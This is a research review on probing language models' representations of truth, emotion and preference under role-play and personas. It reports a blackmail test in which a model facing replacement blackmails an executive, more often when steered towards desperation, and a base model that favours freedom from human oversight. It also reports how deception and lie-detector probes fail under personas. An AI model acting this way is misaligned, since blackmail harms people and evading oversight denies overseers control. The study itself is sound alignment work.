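Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart, and it reached 95% accuracy. The cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, so the two are almost exactly at right angles. What the character would agree with and what is true therefore appear to lie along unrelated directions.

The truth direction *v* and the agreement direction *c* are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.003. Moving an activation *h* a distance *α* along *c* changes the truth reading *v·h* by *α(v·c)*. When both directions have length one, *v·c* is their cosine, so the change is negligible. If the directions had been close together, the truth probe would have been no use for this experiment, because a model that merely knew what Darwin would say would have looked as if it agreed with him.

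But a near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than this makes it sound. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes for several sorts of truth in the same Llama model. A probe for true definitions and a probe for facts about the world had a cosine near zero, yet the definitions probe sorted true factual claims from false ones almost perfectly. Llama's activations contain 8,192 numbers but vary mostly along fewer than 200 directions. Along all the others, a probe's weights are largely noise, which drags the cosine towards zero. Ying and colleagues got a much better measure by weighting the comparison by the covariance of the activations, Σ, which records how they actually vary:

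cosine_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

This version explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another kind, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

The probe's scores are therefore better evidence than the angle. On its original scale, the truth probe gave an average of +0.41 to truths the characters would have accepted, −1.10 to falsehoods they would have accepted and −0.97 to falsehoods they would have rejected. So it barely distinguishes the two kinds of falsehood, which the other probe separates easily. I am more cautious about what the other probe measures.

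 The believed falsehoods are real superseded theories, while the rejected ones include invented claims, so it may partly detect how respectable a falsehood sounds.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, got a very different result from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question with "Yes" already filled in as its reply, and again with "No", and recorded the activation at that one-word answer. A probe trained on these activations learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If *φ(q, a)* is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the margin over a set of questions is

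Σ [*φ(q, correct answer)* − *φ(q, incorrect answer)*]

A positive margin means that correct answers score as more factual. A negative one means that the reading has reversed.

The researchers then opened the chat by announcing that it was opposite day and asking for the opposite of every real answer. They followed this with two examples, including one where the model's scripted reply was that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and was negative by the end of the examples. An ethics probe, trained the same way on questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B too, with more noise.

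Lampinen and colleagues doubted that these probes had ever measured factuality or ethics. In an ordinary chat, the correct answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe could learn either, as with Mallen's Alice prompts. On opposite day the two differ, and Gemma's probe tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises the same problem for deception probes.

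The researchers trained a new factuality probe on ordinary and opposite-day chats together, so that it had to track the facts in both. They tested it on two longer scripts. In one, a chatbot talks about its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some religious traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe's readings on basic science questions stayed roughly steady throughout both scripts, but its readings on questions about the subject of the conversation reversed.

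The model's answers changed too. Gemma answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly in a fresh chat and none after the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The consciousness questions are a less clear test, because scoring them requires assuming that language models have no conscious experiences. The researchers added the chakra script partly for that reason.

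Gemma hadn't written either script. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible, the reading changed in much the same way. The reading also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma but barely changed in the 4-billion one.

Another script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the factuality reading switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A lasting change in what the network represents as true would not keep reversing, and Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role. An addition to the chakra script also supports this conclusion. The user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks what was wrong with its answers, and the model criticises them. The reading then moved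 substantially, but not fully, back towards the correct answers.

Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. In these scripts, the user asks for a science-fiction story, the model supplies one, and the user then asks questions. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilization living inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness and has the same name as the model under test.

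The researchers also tried steering Gemma with a different direction, which they found at the token just before the answer. In a fresh chat, steering with this direction pushes Gemma towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, it made Gemma lean towards "no" on questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, it pushed Gemma towards "yes" both before and after the conversation. A steering direction that works when tested in short chats can therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation. However, this experiment provides little evidence about whether the factuality readings influence behaviour, because those readings come from a different token.

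### Why the two studies disagree

Neither group ran the other's test, and the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Role | A historical figure with some mistaken beliefs | A contrarian, a chatbot making strange claims, or a debater |
| Where the probe reads | A statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
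| Training text for the probe | Plain sentences outside any chat | Answers in a chat, later including opposite day |
| Effect of the role on the reading | Small | Often a reversal |

The choice of model probably doesn't explain everything, because Llama 3.3 70B also shows a large effect under other conditions. Ying and colleagues asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and read its activations over the tokens of its reply. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, barely better than chance. A probe trained on the dishonest person's statements scored 0.28 on ordinary ones, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also reports failures after testing eight earlier probes on personas who contradict the facts.

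The place where the probe reads seems to me the likeliest cause.

One reason is that a claim in the user's turn is something another person has said, so the model can represent it as false without dropping its own role. When the model itself answers "Yes", the activation may also reflect how well the answer suits the current speaker. This would explain why the debate readings change with the speaker, and it would fit the speaker-relative arrangement. It is a conjecture, because no experiment here compares the user's turn with the model's while keeping the role and the probe the same. A direct test would have Llama play Darwin and apply the same probe to the user's statement about the aether and to Darwin's "Yes" when the user asks whether the aether exists.

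Work on instructed lying makes the conjecture more plausible. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to judge statements incorrectly. Probes applied at the token just before the answer could predict whether the model was supposed to say "true" or "false". Information about the coming answer is therefore easy to find at that token, and a truth probe could pick it up by accident. Long and colleagues suggest that the model still represents the facts in its middle layers and switches the answer in later ones, but they acknowledge that their probes can't prove this. A probe trained to predict the answer is also poorly suited to showing that the model still represents the facts.

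In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put a false fact in Qwen3-8B's system prompt and studied the model's activations over the tokens of a reply that treated the fact as true. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations from the middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more than without a false fact. After training on documents about thousands of other false facts, each with its fact in the prompt, the model no longer showed this sign of disbelief.

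So activations in the model's own turn can indicate that what it is saying is false. However, the original model rarely asserted such facts as its own knowledge, so Sutradhar and Roger fed it replies that the trained version had written. The signs of disbelief might be a reaction to text it wouldn't have generated. But in most of Lampinen's experiments, Gemma was also processing text it hadn't written, and its factuality reading still reversed. The two methods may detect different things.

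The kind of role could matter as much as the position. A dishonest person or a contrarian is supposed to say false things, whereas Darwin sincerely believes what he says and is right about many things. Lampinen's chatbot is also sincere within the fiction, and its readings reversed only on the subject of the conversation. Nobody has compared a sincere character with a liar while holding everything else fixed.

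Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite-day chats to test whether the reversals only reflect the habit of giving prescribed answers. The later reversals show that removing this confusion for one prompt doesn't remove it, or something like it, for every conversation. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their kinds of truth and lying at once, and it did well on all of them, so Llama does have directions that follow the facts across those cases. But they warn of a similar limit, since a new kind of deception could still defeat such a probe.

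Context can also move truth readings when no character is involved. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant text can sizeably shift where a sentence falls along a truth direction. Sturgeon's encyclopedia facts control for this, and Lampinen's basic science questions work similarly. The changes on conversation-specific questions in Gemma are too large and too selective to be only a side effect of longer prompts.

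### Speaking as a character and telling a story about one

The model speaks as each side in turn in the debate, but narrates the story as an author. The story is over by the time the user asks a question, and the model can then answer as the Assistant. Stories might have a weak effect because they are explicitly fictional, or because the model has no role left to play. They also differ from the conversations in subject and form, so comparing the two can't show which difference is responsible.

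It doesn't test attribution directly either. The questions were about what is true, not what the people living inside the Sun believe, and nobody looked for those beliefs in Gemma's activations. In the debate, the probe likewise shows the position of the side that is answering, and nobody measured how the network represents the opponent's view at that point. These experiments suggest that speaking as Marta the engineer would affect what the network represents as true more than writing a story about her would. They don't show whether the network represents her loyalty along the same direction in both cases.

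Lampinen and colleagues used the ethics probe only in the opposite-day test, not in the debate or after the stories. They also never retrained it on opposite-day chats, as they did the factuality probe. Its reading may therefore have reversed only because the prescribed answers did, without any change in the model's values, just as a person with unchanged values would answer "yes" on opposite day when asked whether cruelty is fine.

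Ying and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a model's representations of ethics and factual truth change together. They found that probes for factual truth also worked on replies about whether an action was wrong, and that probes for ethics also worked on factual statements. But their test with the dishonest person used only factual statements, so it can't show whether a role that disturbs how the model represents truth also disturbs how it represents ethics. Experiments that read a model's preferences while it plays an evil persona come closer to answering that question.

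*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* is a behavioural study of the case where the mistaken character is the Assistant itself. The researchers wrote documents saying that Qwen3 believes a false claim, such as an error about an obscure enzyme, and that the claim is false. When they put the documents in the prompt, the model learned to attribute the belief to Qwen3 but didn't act on it. When they fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 such documents, it sometimes acted as though the claim were true, usually more often when the system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the system prompt called it Claude. It did so most often when the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3.

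The model adopted a false belief less readily when acting on it could hurt the user, such as a false belief about the conditions in which a toxic gas can form. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* therefore proposes harmful beliefs as a slightly better test, since a model may refuse to role-play a belief it represents as dangerous. The Qwen researchers suggest that whatever produces the persona may have values of its own, or that the Assistant's concern for safety partly counteracts its tendency to make the predicted mistake. They also note that the harmful claims might just have been less plausible. Even a plain system prompt that names the model Qwen3 might work as an instruction to behave as the documents describe, in which case the model would be playing a part there too.

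## How a model keeps track of whose emotion is whose

Emotions are closer to values than beliefs about milk or the aether are. If Marta the engineer dreads telling her colleagues that she is leaving, she is treating leaving them as bad. Emotions are also convenient for experiments, because a researcher can script a conversation between two parties and give each of them any emotion, such as an angry human talking to a calm AI, or the reverse. Varying the emotion and its owner separately lets the researcher check whether the network sorts emotions by who has them or by whose turn it is to speak.

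### Emotion vectors taken from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, ran this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first needed a way to read emotions from activations. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling each one. The stories could not contain the emotion word or its synonyms, so the emotion had to come across through details such as sweaty palms. The vector for an emotion *e* is

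*v_e* = *h̄_e* − *h̄*

where *h̄_e* is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and *h̄* is the average over all 171 emotions. The researchers then removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. They describe the texts as third-person stories, although their prompt asked for a mix of first- and third-person narration.

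The vectors come from fictional characters, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested separately whether they influence the Assistant. They had the Assistant choose between activities in pairs, drawn from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more strongly an activity's name activated the "blissful" vector, the more the Assistant tended to prefer that activity (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

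Steering also changed the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens naming half of the activities raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, while the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

This shows that directions learned from stories affect the Assistant's stated preferences, but the steering may have made the model misinterpret the options, which wouldn't be a change in the Assistant's values. When the researchers asked for a description of defrauding elderly people while steering towards "blissful", the reply at moderate strength was "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the preference experiment, the reply no longer mentioned fraud and was about making someone's day brighter.

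A blackmail test gives better evidence about conduct. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, which learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In this test, the researchers steered the model throughout the scenario and not only at the words for one option. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly along the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and steering it equally along the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

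The same vectors also respond to the user's emotion. The researchers used eight prompts where the user's emotion would differ from that of a suitable reply, such as a complaint about a useless answer. They read the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two readings were barely correlated (r = 0.11), and the reading at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply much better than the earlier one (0.87 against 0.59). So a single vector, such as the one for calm, can apply to the user at one token and to the Assistant a few tokens later.

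### Two speakers and four kinds of probe

If the vector for calm applies to whoever is speaking, the network needs some other way to represent the emotion of the person who isn't. To look for it, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI, with an emotion chosen at random for each. For every emotion, they then computed four probes, depending on whose emotion it was and whose tokens they averaged over:

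| Tokens | The human's emotion | The AI's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| AI's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

If the network had a dedicated direction for the AI's own anger, the probe for the AI's anger on the human's turns would resemble the one for the AI's anger on its own turns. If it used one direction for everybody's anger, all four probes would be alike. If it represented anger relative to the speaker, the probe for the human's anger on the human's turns should match the probe for the AI's anger on the AI's turns, and the two probes for the listener's anger should match each other.

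The results fit the speaker-relative arrangement. The two present-speaker probes were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker probes, but the present-speaker probes were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker ones.

Noise is less of a concern here than with Ying and colleagues' truth probes, where it pushed the cosine similarity towards zero. Sofroniew and colleagues computed all four probes in the same way from the same dialogues, so noise should also have reduced the similarity between the pairs that matched.

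Sofroniew and colleagues then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and found the same pattern. They found it again when they presented the dialogue as a story the Assistant tells at a user's request. Every line of that story belongs to the Assistant's turn, yet the network still treats each character as the present speaker when that character talks. "Speaker" here therefore means whoever is talking in the text, even when the Assistant is producing the words.

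This is good evidence against an anger direction specific to the Assistant, at least among the representations these probes can find. Sofroniew and colleagues say they can't rule out Assistant-specific representations that they missed. The experiment may also have been unlikely to find them, because the AI in the dialogues is a scripted character that can be spiteful, jealous or exuberant on request. The experiment therefore compares two characters whose words the model reads, and neither is the Assistant answering as its default self.

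The other-speaker emotions are also arranged much like the present-speaker ones. If fear is close to panic and far from joy in one set, the same is true in the other. But this similarity probably reflects how emotion words relate to each other in general, so two sets of probes could share an arrangement simply because both concern emotions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the story experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had no assistant training. The main axis of variation again ran from negative to positive emotions, and it correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Much of the arrangement was already present in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a network looks up for each token before its first layer runs.

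### What the other-speaker directions do

Steering gives some idea of what the other-speaker probes represent. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model's reply to a user message containing only "Hi, Claude." Steering along the present-speaker direction for fear made the Assistant sound afraid and beg for help, while the other-speaker direction for fear made it reassure the user with "You're safe." The other-speaker direction for anger made it apologise for an inconvenience that nobody had mentioned. The other-speaker directions seem to make the network respond as though the user had the emotion, as one would expect if it uses them for attribution. The result for surprise was less clear, since steering along its other-speaker direction made the Assistant welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

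The apology could also mean that the direction represents the Assistant's reaction to an angry person rather than the anger itself. The geometry partly supports this. The present-speaker vectors closest to other-speaker anger were "sorry" (a cosine of 0.355), "guilty" and "docile". For other-speaker nervousness, they were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". But a cosine of 0.355 means that "sorry" accounts for only about 13% of the squared length of the other-speaker anger vector.

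Part of the overlap may come from how the researchers made the dialogues. They assigned the emotions at random, but a model asked to write an angry human and a cheerful AI may still have the AI apologise. An "anger" probe on the AI's turns would then pick up some of that apology. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A similar problem could arise with values, where a probe for the user's loyalty on the Assistant's tokens might detect the Assistant's approval of that loyalty.

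Research on pain could be read as evidence that models have a dedicated representation of themselves. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from each of 25 open-weight models. They averaged the activations for sentences about injury, grief, humiliation and other kinds of pain, then subtracted the average for control sentences about states such as fear and anger. In conversations, the pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern.

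But the pain direction also worked in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as the Assistant, and it responded more strongly to first-person sentences about pain than to third-person ones. So it may represent the pain of whoever is speaking, which is the model's own only when the model speaks as itself. Researchers could test this by having the model speak as an injured character. The direction should respond to that character's pain if it represents the current speaker's pain, but not if it represents only the Assistant's.

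### People who are mentioned but not speaking

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. At a word such as "her", referring back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. The network apparently retrieves each person's emotion when that person comes up again, much as it retrieves Carla's belief about the cup. In this case, though, the researchers only read the activations and didn't swap them between stories to test the mechanism.

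This result doesn't quite fit the idea that the model represents emotions only as the present speaker's or the other speaker's. The friend isn't speaking, yet the friend's calm shows up on the ordinary story-based vector, which is closer to the present-speaker probes than to the other-speaker ones. Many of the stories used to derive these vectors also had a narrator describing a character in the third person, and a direction reserved for the present speaker should fail to capture that character's emotions.

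In another test, an emotion vector became more active even though nobody in the text had expressed that emotion. A user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers while the model was still reading the user's cheerful words, before the Assistant had begun to reply.

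Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as tracking the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next. In a dialogue, this is usually the speaker's emotion, but it can also be that of the person under discussion or one that suits the situation. The model represents the other speaker's emotion with a separate set of directions. The dialogues had only two parties, so they can't show how the model would represent an absent third person's emotion during a conversation.

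### The search for a lasting emotional state

Even if a vector is active only where an emotion is relevant, the network might still keep a running record of each character's mood somewhere else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a record using texts that begin by stating how a character feels. They trained a single classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt, based on the network's activations while that character spoke or wrote. Random guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time.

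| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different one | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

Despite these promising figures, the classifier didn't generalise to ordinary documents. Its readings there were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training texts.

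The 39% result supports the same conclusion. The classifier did worst on the neutral topics, where the character's words contained no clues to the emotion. For those topics, the researchers used existing emotionless dialogues and added only an introduction about the character's mood. For the other texts, a model wrote the character's words after being given the emotion, so it could have left clues in them.

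The researchers also looked for hidden emotions by training probes on characters who feel one thing and display another, such as a man who is desperate after losing a promotion but talks about it calmly. The probes instead responded when someone denied or deflected an emotion that the context implied. Steering with the fear probe's vector made a character who owed money to a violent man say that he wasn't afraid of anything. Steering with these vectors had little effect on blackmail, although one might expect suppressed anger to increase it.

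Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting record may be nonlinear or may be stored in the keys and values that attention uses. ("Value" here is a technical term unrelated to moral values.) Each layer stores a key and a value for every token. At later tokens, attention uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens to draw on, then retrieves their values. A character's mood could be stored this way without appearing in the residual stream at every token, and attention could retrieve it when needed. The failed search is compatible with this explanation but is not evidence for it.

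### Does it matter who had the experience?

Berg and Kaiser (2026) showed in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* that this store can hold emotional information that affects later choices. ("Valence" means how positive or negative a state is.) They told a model that it was in "Zone W6" or "Zone H0", both meaningless labels, and had it write a few sentences about its experience there, six times for each zone. They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it towards positive or negative emotion only during the passages about one zone. After switching the steering off, they asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

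The words were the same with and without steering, so any change in the choice had to come from the stored keys and values. Berg and Kaiser measured it as

Δ*m* = [log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone)]_with steering − [log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone)]_without steering

In one session with the open model OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised the bracketed difference from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplied the odds of choosing the steered zone by almost six. Five of the seven models tested showed a reliable effect. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects, and in most of the models steering hardly affected how accurately they could repeat the passages. Steering therefore seems to change how good or bad a zone appears to the model without erasing the text's description of it.

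Berg and Kaiser then asked whether it matters whose visit they steer. In some conversations, the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, and in others the model's own visit. The model always chose for itself. If the network stored the steered feeling as Maya's, it should have had less influence on the model's choice. The table shows the effect of steering Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering the model's own:

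| | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, asked where to stay or what to leave | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, told it will be sent to one zone | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation, asked where to stay or what to leave | 0.88 | 0.80 | – |

Most of the ratios are close to one. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, by about as much as it changed the model's own choices. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the network attaches the feeling to the zone, so that it applies to anyone who has to choose, rather than to the particular visitor who felt it.

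The owner of the feeling might make so little difference because one person's bad experience can also be evidence about a place. If a friend has a miserable time at a hotel, you will probably avoid it too, and expect other people to do the same, while still knowing that the bad time was your friend's. Similarly, the network could have recorded that the feeling was Maya's and still treated it as information about the zone. A better test would give Maya tastes opposite to the Assistant's, so that the Assistant should avoid places she enjoys.

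The third row suggests that ownership has some effect. When both visitors appeared in the same conversation, steering Maya's visits had less effect than steering the model's own, by 12% in OLMo and 20% in Qwen. The researchers built the vector from first-person passages and added the same one whoever was visiting, so only the text identified the owner. Their experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the model represents a naturally occurring feeling together with its owner, and they say it is unknown whether any representation of valence belongs exclusively to the model.

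In OLMo, the link between stored valence and choice was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The valence direction barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.995 between all training stages. Later training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

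Sofroniew and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotion vectors already shifted preferences in the base version of Claude. Both results may be right, because Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model directly on the words for each option, whereas the effect of Berg and Kaiser's steering had to carry over from an earlier passage to a later choice.

### Emotions pass and values last

A value is a lasting disposition to choose in certain ways. Marta's dread will fade once she has told her colleagues, but if she is loyal, she was loyal before the rival firm called and will still be loyal on days when nothing tests her loyalty. The failure to find a lasting record of emotion is therefore weak evidence about whether a network keeps a lasting record of values. The Assistant's values come largely from training, so they can be stored in the network's weights and affect its choices without any activation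 that stays on throughout a conversation.

An emotion also does not identify the value behind it, since anger accompanied the protection of vulnerable people in one case and promoted coercion in another. The "angry" vector was active while the Assistant considered, and then refused, a request to get young people on low incomes to spend more on a game with gambling-like features. In the blackmail test, mildly steering the model along the same vector made blackmail more common.

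Sofroniew and colleagues' preference scores also suggest that training can change what a model prefers with little change in its emotional readings. The base model ranked being free from human oversight slightly above proofreading (1619 against 1574). After later training, being free from oversight scored far below proofreading (620 against 1679). Yet its "hostile" reading fell only from 0.012 to 0.011, and its "blissful" reading from 0.006 to zero, when readings across activities ranged from about −0.02 to 0.04. These are only two of the 171 emotions, measured while the model processed the name of the activity, so another emotion's vector might have shown the change.

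How closely the vectors resemble emotions is also debatable. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that they alter Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. A person who gets angry, for example, keeps noticing insults and looking for a fight even some time later. If the vectors don't affect behaviour even for that long, they are a poor guide to how a network would represent a commitment that is supposed to last for years.

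## One preference direction used by several personas

Emotion vectors taken from stories can predict which activities the Assistant prefers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) instead used a model's choices between tasks to find a direction in its activations that predicts its preferences, then had the model play other characters. One of them is Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and hates helping anyone learn. When the model plays Kross, it prefers the harmful requests that the Assistant avoids.

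If the direction represents only the Assistant's preferences, harmful requests should still score low on it while the model plays Kross. If it represents those of whichever character the model is playing, the scores should change with the character. Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, the model whose factuality readings reversed on opposite day.

### From choices to utilities

The method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which described two states of the world to models, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. It presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. Gilg and colleagues instead gave the model two tasks and told it to choose one and complete it. The tasks included real users' questions, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

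The next step assumes that each task has a utility *μ* and that the model's preferences vary a little at random from one choice to the next. In the simplest version,

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(*μ_A* − *μ_B*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.5 into 69%, and a difference of 1.5 into 93%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model picks a maths puzzle over formatting a spreadsheet 69% of the time, and the spreadsheet over writing a threatening letter 93% of the time. The puzzle's utility must be 0.5 above the spreadsheet's, and the letter's must be 1.5 below it. Only differences matter, so we can put the spreadsheet at 0, the puzzle at 0.5 and the letter at −1.5. From these utilities, we can predict that the model will pick the puzzle over the letter with probability Φ(2), or about 98% of the time.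 If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If it picked the letter half the time, no three utilities would fit, and the model wouldn't have a consistent ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues also give each option its own variance and divide the difference by √(*σ_A*² + *σ_B*²), which brings the prediction closer to 50% for options that the model treats inconsistently. Because 6,000 tasks make about 18 million pairs, too many to compare in practice, an algorithm selects the most informative ones. In an earlier write-up of the Gemma project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, about 15 comparisons per task gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with those from repeat runs.

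The Assistant makes these choices without any prompt about values, so they are a reasonable place to look for endorsement. They can also reveal dispositions that a direct question might miss. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models similar choices between questions and had them answer the ones they picked. The models avoided questions where the asker was unlikely to welcome an honest answer. But a preference between tasks may not affect anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) told models that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. The preferences didn't work as incentives.

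### Predicting a utility from one activation

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on Gemma's activations at the token that closes the user's turn, using prompts that each contained a single task. For tasks left out of training, the probe's estimates correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87.

Gemma likes maths and fiction, so a probe could get many of the utilities roughly right by detecting maths rather than preferences. To find out how well the text alone predicts the utilities, the researchers fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a list of numbers. The probe on Gemma's activations made better predictions, and its advantage was larger on a topic absent from both probes' training data.

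The text itself still contains much of the information. In the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the author reports that a strong encoder did almost as well as a probe on the base version of Gemma.

A more informative test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. The researchers told the model that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, or the reverse, and then tested it on tasks such as a maths problem about cheese. The probe's score for a task rose and fell with the model's tendency to choose it (r = 0.88). They also changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by, say, TED talks on AI. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50. The task's subject was the same in both versions, so a probe that only recognised subjects would have missed the difference.

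### What happens under the evil persona

For Kross, the researchers paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites. They read the probe at the end of the user's turn and again at the end of a prefilled model turn. In the model's turn, harmful items scored on average 4.52 below harmless ones when Gemma answered as the Assistant, and 1.15 above them when it played Kross. The researchers had trained the probe only on the Assistant's choices. Scores from the text-encoder probe, trained on the same utilities, didn't reverse under the same persona prompts.

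The direction therefore seems to track what the current persona favours, and is unlikely to stand for a fixed set of good things, such as harmless requests. The reversal also depends on the persona. With Aura, a character who believes it has subjective experience, the gap between harmful and harmless items narrowed but did not reverse.

But the reversal on harm appeared only in Gemma and only in the model's turn. At the end of the user's turn, Gemma's gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse. In the other model, Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap shrank at both positions without reversing.

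The two positions are also relevant to the disagreement between the two studies of truth, because here the role and the probe stay the same while the turn changes. The harm result fits the conjecture that playing a part mainly affects readings in the model's own turn, but a second result does not. The preference probe also separates true statements from false ones, and when Gemma played a compulsive liar, the difference reversed even at the end of the user's turn, from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations. Gemma has processed the whole message by that point, so the activation may partly reflect the reply it is about to give.

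A probe for preferences also responds to truth. Similarly, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) found a single axis that represents both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a factual claim. If Gemma has such an axis, a liar's preference for falsehoods would show up on it.

Switching Qwen's persona between Democrat and Republican cleanly reversed which party's statements scored higher, although personas didn't reverse its readings for harm. In Gemma, the Democrat prompt had a large effect and the Republican prompt almost none.

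### Testing one persona's probe on another

The reversal shows that the direction responds to a change of persona, but a probe could get harm right and most of a character's other preferences wrong. To test this, Gilg and colleagues measured a full set of utilities for each of seven personas, with the Assistant as the one that has no persona prompt. They chose the other six from a larger group so that their preferences would differ widely:

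- Aura prefers reflection to routine formatting.
- A mathematician wants problems with definite answers.
- A strategist seeks influence and despises servile work.
- A contrarian wants whatever nobody else would pick.
- A slacker wants the quickest task, such as saying whether sharks are mammals.
- Damien Kross wants to cause harm.

They then trained a probe on each persona and applied it to the activations of the others. The Assistant's utilities correlate with Kross's at −0.146, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would have about that correlation with Kross's utilities. When the probe trained on the Assistant was applied to Kross's activations, its estimates correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243.

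That is a small correlation, explaining about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. The change of sign matters most, because it means the probe picks up something about what Kross likes and isn't just tracking what the Assistant likes. In all 42 combinations of personas, the probe did better than the correlation between the two personas' utilities, and the average transfer was about 0.44.

The figure for Kross depends on how the researchers measure it. In the earlier write-up, they tested the same character with a slightly different probe and fewer tasks, and got −0.16. Their claims have also become more modest since the conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they claim only that some preference information transfers.

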